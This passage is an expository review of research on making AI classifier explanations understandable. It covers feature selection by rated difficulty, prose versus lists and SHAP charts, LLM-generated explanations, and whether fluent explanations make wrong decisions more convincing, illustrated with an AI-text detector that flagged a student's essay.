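### Choosing features by their ratings

Rossberg, Kleinberg and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Explanations*, used the scale to choose a classifier's features. They worked with two public datasets. One describes a phone company's customers and whether they left, and the other contains health measurements of smokers and non-smokers. The procedure has five steps:

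1. People rate the features with the scale. The researchers reverse the scores, so that each feature has a "cost" from 1 (easiest to understand) to 5 (hardest).
2. A standard statistical method picks the ten most predictive features, using 70% of the data.
3. The researchers keep the five of these ten with the lowest cost.
4. They train a classifier on those five features and test it on the other 30% of the data.
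5. For comparison, they train the same kind of classifier on the five most predictive features, whatever their ratings.

The researchers tried this with a single decision tree and with a random forest, a large collection of decision trees. The accuracies below are balanced, meaning they average the accuracy on the two classes, so a classifier can't score well by always choosing the more common one.

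| Data and classifier | Accuracy, most predictive five | Accuracy, easiest five of ten | Cost, most predictive five | Cost, easiest five of ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customers, decision tree | 74.6% | 73.1% | 2.15 | 1.84 |
| Customers, random forest | 75.1% | 75.3% | 2.06 | 1.76 |
| Smoking, decision tree | 76.1% | 75.6% | 2.56 | 2.20 |
| Smoking, random forest | 75.7% | 75.5% | 2.56 | 2.20 |

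Choosing easier features lowered accuracy by 1.5 percentage points at most, and one classifier was slightly more accurate with them. There is no sign of a large loss, but each figure comes from a single split of the data into training and test cases, so a different split could easily change such small gaps.

The lower difficulty scores are less impressive because the procedure picks the five easiest features out of ten, which can't have a higher average score than any other five. The ratings were also imprecise. After the researchers removed hurried and incomplete responses, 54 people remained, which gave each feature only 13 or 14 ratings on average, and people disagreed a good deal. Some features will have seemed easy by chance, and picking the best-rated ones favours those, so a second group of people would probably find the chosen features a little harder than the table suggests.

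Surprisingly, people rated whether the customer had a partner as the hardest customer feature and hearing in the left ear as the hardest health feature, ahead of liver enzymes that appear only as abbreviations. Rossberg and colleagues suspect that people were unsure how the data recorded these values. Average sentence length could cause similar confusion, since readers can't tell from the name whether punctuation marks count as words.

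The researchers then turned SHAP values into sentences. For a numerical feature, each sentence gives the person's own value and whether it is above or below average, which gives readers some idea of the normal range that a bare figure lacks. But some sentences were hard to understand even when the features were easy. One customer's explanation includes the phrase "techsupport category is not No". It also lists not having a month-to-month contract as counting against the prediction that the customer will stay, when most people would expect the opposite.

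Rossberg and colleagues consider the new explanations more understandable at face value, but had not yet tested them on users. Their study therefore provides evidence about accuracy and people's ratings of features, but not about users' comprehension, predictions or decisions.

### The procedure applied to an AI detector

The same steps would work for document statistics. In this invented example, a developer has found the six most predictive features for an AI detector and wants to keep three.

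| Feature | Predictive rank | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Entropy of word use | 1 | 4.2 |
| Lexical diversity | 2 | 3.1 |
| First-person words | 3 | 1.7 |
| Gunning Fog index | 4 | 3.9 |
| Mean sentence length | 5 | 1.5 |
| Long words | 6 | 1.9 |

The three most predictive features have an average difficulty of 3.0. The three easiest, with an average of 1.7, are mean sentence length, first-person words and long words. The detector that flagged the student's essay uses these three features, so a developer who followed the procedure would end up with that detector. The student would understand every feature name in the explanation but still not know whether 26 words per sentence is unusual or what would happen if they removed the last few uses of "I".

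The loss of accuracy could also be larger for text than for customer records. The phone company's most predictive features happened to include familiar ones, such as the contract and the monthly charges. In Shan and colleagues' detector, the most important features were the less familiar ones, lexical diversity and entropy.

For an AI detector, a few percentage points of accuracy matter a great deal. If the easier features lowered accuracy on human essays from 95% to 90%, the detector would flag ten honest students in every hundred instead of five. Half of the honest students who received the clearer explanation would not have been flagged by the more accurate detector.

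A developer could avoid this by keeping all the features in the classifier and leaving the difficult ones out of the explanation. Rossberg and colleagues raise this possibility in their earlier paper but note that the explanation may then omit relevant features. If the classifier had based its decision about the student on entropy, an explanation that mentioned only sentence length would be easy to read but seriously misleading.

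### The same numbers as prose

Other researchers have kept the features and changed the presentation. Forrest, Sripada and colleagues (2018), in *Towards making NLG a voice for interpretable Machine Learning*, compared a LIME feature list with computer-generated prose (NLG stands for natural language generation). Both explained why a neural network had refused someone credit. The list gave nine facts about the applicant, each with a weight such as −0.4091315961509456. To produce the prose, a program filled in templates with the same nine facts, starting with the most influential.

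The 39 participants came from social media, and all but four reported having at least a bachelor's degree. Sixteen saw the list and 23 saw the prose.

| Question | List | Prose | Significant difference? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own understanding, from 1 to 5 | 3.63 | 4.35 | Yes |
| Correct on the most influential feature | 81% | 91% | No |
| Correct on features in favour of credit | 90% | 64% | Yes |
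| Correct on features against credit | 93% | 83% | No |
| Belief that the decision was close, from 1 to 5 (correct answer 1) | 2.00 | 1.30 | Yes |

People who read the prose felt they understood the decision better, but they did better on one comprehension question and worse on another. In the list, a minus sign marked every feature that had counted against the applicant, so readers could quickly see which ones had helped. Readers of the prose had to find the helpful features in the last sentence. The list's advantage is somewhat uncertain because the statistical test appears to treat each person's answers as independent.

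The prose probably did better on the last question because it stated that 81% of the total influence was towards refusal and 19% towards approval. But these percentages do not measure how close a decision was, so template prose can make a misleading number easier to remember. In the flagged essay, the contributions were +1.2, +0.6 and −0.2, so 90% of the influence was towards AI. Readers would think the case was clear-cut, although the probability was only 0.73 and shorter sentences alone would have reversed the decision.

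Forrest and colleagues deliberately chose an applicant whom the network refused but whose record in the data was positive. They did not ask participants whether the decision deserved a challenge, but they suggest that future studies should. That would be a much better question for the student's case than which feature came first.

### The same numbers as charts

Users usually see SHAP values as charts. Collaris, Liang and colleagues tested three of these charts in *Evaluating the utility of feature importance visualizations in SHAP* (2026), with 546 participants who all had at least a bachelor's degree. The charts explained a program's predictions of Boston house prices, using features such as the crime rate and the number of rooms.

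A bar chart has one bar per feature, pointing left or right. A waterfall plot places the bars end to end, from the average prediction to the final one. A force plot puts all the features in a single strip, with those that raise the price on one side and those that lower it on the other. Each participant used two of the three charts and answered nine questions about each.

The table gives estimates for a typical participant in the first of two experiments, calculated from the published regression coefficients.

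| Questions about | Bar chart | Waterfall plot | Force plot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which features matter most | 87% | 88% | 77% |
| Which way features count | 44% | 47% | 44% |
| Combined effects of features | 49% | 56% | 40% |

Collaris and colleagues measured comprehension and found that it depended somewhat on the chart. Comprehension was worse overall with the force plot, mainly when people saw it first. The waterfall plot was not significantly better than the bar chart when people saw it first, even for combined effects, which it is designed to show, but it did slightly better when they saw it second. Redesigning the waterfall and force plots brought no notable improvement in a follow-up experiment. The researchers tentatively recommend bar charts, which are simpler. People with better visual skills or more knowledge of AI did not need a different chart.

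The low scores in the second row are partly due to two questions about what would happen to the price if a feature increased. SHAP values don't show this, yet 91% of participants expected the price to rise or fall. Collaris and colleagues think the participants relied on common sense, for instance that more crime makes houses cheaper. The program might not have learned that pattern, or might apply it only to some houses.

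Xuan and colleagues had already found this habit in their interviews, and the new result shows that it is very common among graduates, at least with house prices. The same mistake leads the student to delete the remaining uses of "I". A better chart can't prevent it, because the information is missing from all three.

### Text written by a language model

A template can only repeat the numbers it receives, while a language model can also explain what the features mean. *ContextualSHAP* is a software package that combines SHAP charts with text from ChatGPT. The developer provides readable feature names and descriptions, background on the task, and a description of the intended reader.

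In *ContextualSHAP*, Dwiyanti, Wibisono and Nambo (2025) tried the package on a program that predicts liver disease from laboratory results and facts such as age and sex. Five lay people and two doctors rated three versions from 1 to 5 for how understandable they were.

| Version | Lay people | Doctors |
|---|---|---|
| SHAP charts only | 1.55 | 3.25 |
| Charts with general ChatGPT text | 2.64 | 3.90 |
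| Charts with text based on the added context | 3.28 | 4.20 |

The lay people's ratings more than doubled, but the best version scored only slightly above the middle of the scale. The averages are rough because so few people took part, and the researchers did not test comprehension or decisions.

During development, ChatGPT sometimes confused the program's average prediction with its prediction for the patient. Dwiyanti and colleagues added definitions to the instructions to prevent this. Lay readers would have been unlikely to notice the error, because the text is meant for people who can't interpret the chart.

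A subtler problem is that readers of the published sample text can't easily tell where its claims come from. The text gives the patient's level of a liver enzyme, says that this value raised the predicted risk, and adds that alcohol may be the cause. The enzyme level comes from the patient's record and its effect on the predicted risk comes from the program, but the remark about alcohol comes from ChatGPT's general knowledge. An AI detector with the same design might report that an essay has few first-person words and add that the writer seems not to have drawn on personal experience. The second claim would sound like a finding even though the detector had only counted pronouns.

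Some evidence suggests that generated prose can improve comprehension too. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier experiment by Martens and colleagues, in which people read short stories that a language model had written from SHAP values. By an objective measure, these readers understood the program's reasoning much better than people who saw the SHAP output itself, but they were no more or less likely to agree with its decisions. Forrest and colleagues' mixed result may therefore be due more to their long template text than to prose in general.

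### Developers who write for other developers

*ContextualSHAP* depends on the developer for its feature descriptions, so the developer still has to decide what to tell the reader. Most developers have no training in writing for lay users.

Nahar, Abba Omar and colleagues (2025), in *Policy alone is probably not the solution*, asked 194 people on a graduate course in software engineering and machine learning to explain a device that checks photographs of the eye for diabetic retinopathy, a complication of diabetes. Nurses or volunteers would operate the device, and patients would receive the results. Participants first had lectures and a lab session on explanation techniques. The task was designed to take each of them about eight hours, and its instructions included a policy that required clear, accessible documentation in plain language.

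The researchers thought that most participants wrote explanations the intended readers would not understand. The most common fault was writing as if for other developers. Some explanations relied on medical jargon, contained technical errors or ignored how a nurse would use the device.

In the first experiment, it made little difference whether the policy was one sentence or a detailed list, or whether it had a stated purpose. In the second, stricter enforcement led participants to meet more of the formal requirements, but most of their explanations were still unsuitable for medical staff and patients.

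Nahar and colleagues themselves assessed the explanations, drawing on interviews with medical professionals and patients, so the experiment doesn't measure how much a nurse or patient would have understood. The device also classified images, not text. But the most common fault has little to do with medicine. Someone who builds an AI detector could just as easily forget that a teacher may not know what entropy means.

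### Fluent reasons for wrong decisions

The main objection to plainer wording is that it may make the classifier's mistakes more convincing. A teacher can ignore a chart that makes no sense, but may accept a wrong flag if a fluent paragraph explains it.

Marusich and colleagues tested this with 320 online participants. Each saw tables describing 20 people and judged either whether a person's income was above a threshold or whether a student had passed a course. OpenAI's language model GPT-4o supplied predictions, and roughly 70% of them were correct. A quarter of the participants saw only the prediction. The others also saw an explanation that GPT-4o had written in a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive style.

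None of the explanations significantly changed participants' accuracy. Participants followed predictions more often when they saw a neutral explanation than when they saw the prediction alone. In an unplanned analysis, much of this extra agreement was with wrong predictions. The extremely persuasive style did not raise agreement further, perhaps because people found it unconvincing. A neutral style may therefore be riskier than an extremely persuasive one.

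The news study is closer to the problem of judging an essay. In *The Explanation Makes Sense* (2026), Wang, Khatiwada and colleagues asked 124 online workers to classify short political news items as left, centre or right. Each worker judged three items, saw GPT-4o's label and reasons for each, then judged the items again. The reasons concerned tone and content, not document statistics. The researchers treated the publisher's known political leaning as the right answer.

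| GPT-4o's label | Matched the publisher's leaning before | Matched it after |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 68% | 76% |
| Wrong | 26% | 18% |
| All items | 47% | 47% |

Workers changed 19 answers from wrong to right and 19 from right to wrong, so their overall accuracy did not change. Their confidence rose from 5.3 to 5.8 out of 7, and the rise was about the same whether GPT-4o was right or wrong.

Half the workers saw a one-sentence reason and half saw three points. Those who saw the longer version changed 37 answers, while those who saw the shorter one changed 14. The extra changes did not improve accuracy, because in both groups as many answers became wrong as became right (14 each with the longer version and five each with the shorter). The other changes were from one wrong answer to another.

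Wang and colleagues did not test a group that saw the label without reasons, so the label alone might have caused many of these changes. Which answers were wrong is also debatable, because a left-leaning newspaper can publish a neutral article. Two trained researchers independently labelled the items, and their labels matched the publisher's leaning on 90% and 82% of them. The result suggests that the workers moved towards GPT-4o's answer about as readily when it conflicted with the reference label as when it matched.

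Together, the two studies support a moderate version of the objection. Prose seems to make the classifier's decisions more convincing without helping people tell correct decisions from incorrect ones, but it did not lower overall accuracy in either study. Highlighting can cause the same problem. In Lai and Tan's experiment with hotel reviews, even randomly highlighted words made people follow the classifier more often.

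Prose explanations can also give readers a reason they can dispute. One worker rejected GPT-4o's label because "It is focusing on the policy being discussed, not how it is being discussed." Zhang and colleagues reported small improvements in judging difficult toxic posts when explanations spelled out what a post implied. In both cases, readers could compare the stated reason with the text. A teacher can check that an essay averages 26 words per sentence, but not whether that is good evidence that AI wrote it, however well the explanation is written. Explanations based on document statistics are therefore probably more likely to persuade readers without good reason, though nobody has measured this.

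Such persuasion can do harm even if accuracy stays the same. A teacher who accepts more flags, both correct and incorrect, will catch more students who used AI but also accuse more who did not, and most schools would consider the false accusations worse.

A more promising use of plain language is to tell readers what the numbers do not show, as Xuan and colleagues' chatbot did with some success. For the flagged essay, a designer could write: "Your essay has fewer first-person words than most human essays in our data, and this counted towards AI. It does not show who wrote the essay. Removing more of these words would raise the AI score." This is longer than "first-person words: +0.6", but a student who saw only that figure might remove first-person words and raise the score. An experiment could compare the two versions by asking students what they would change and teachers which flags they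 would accept.
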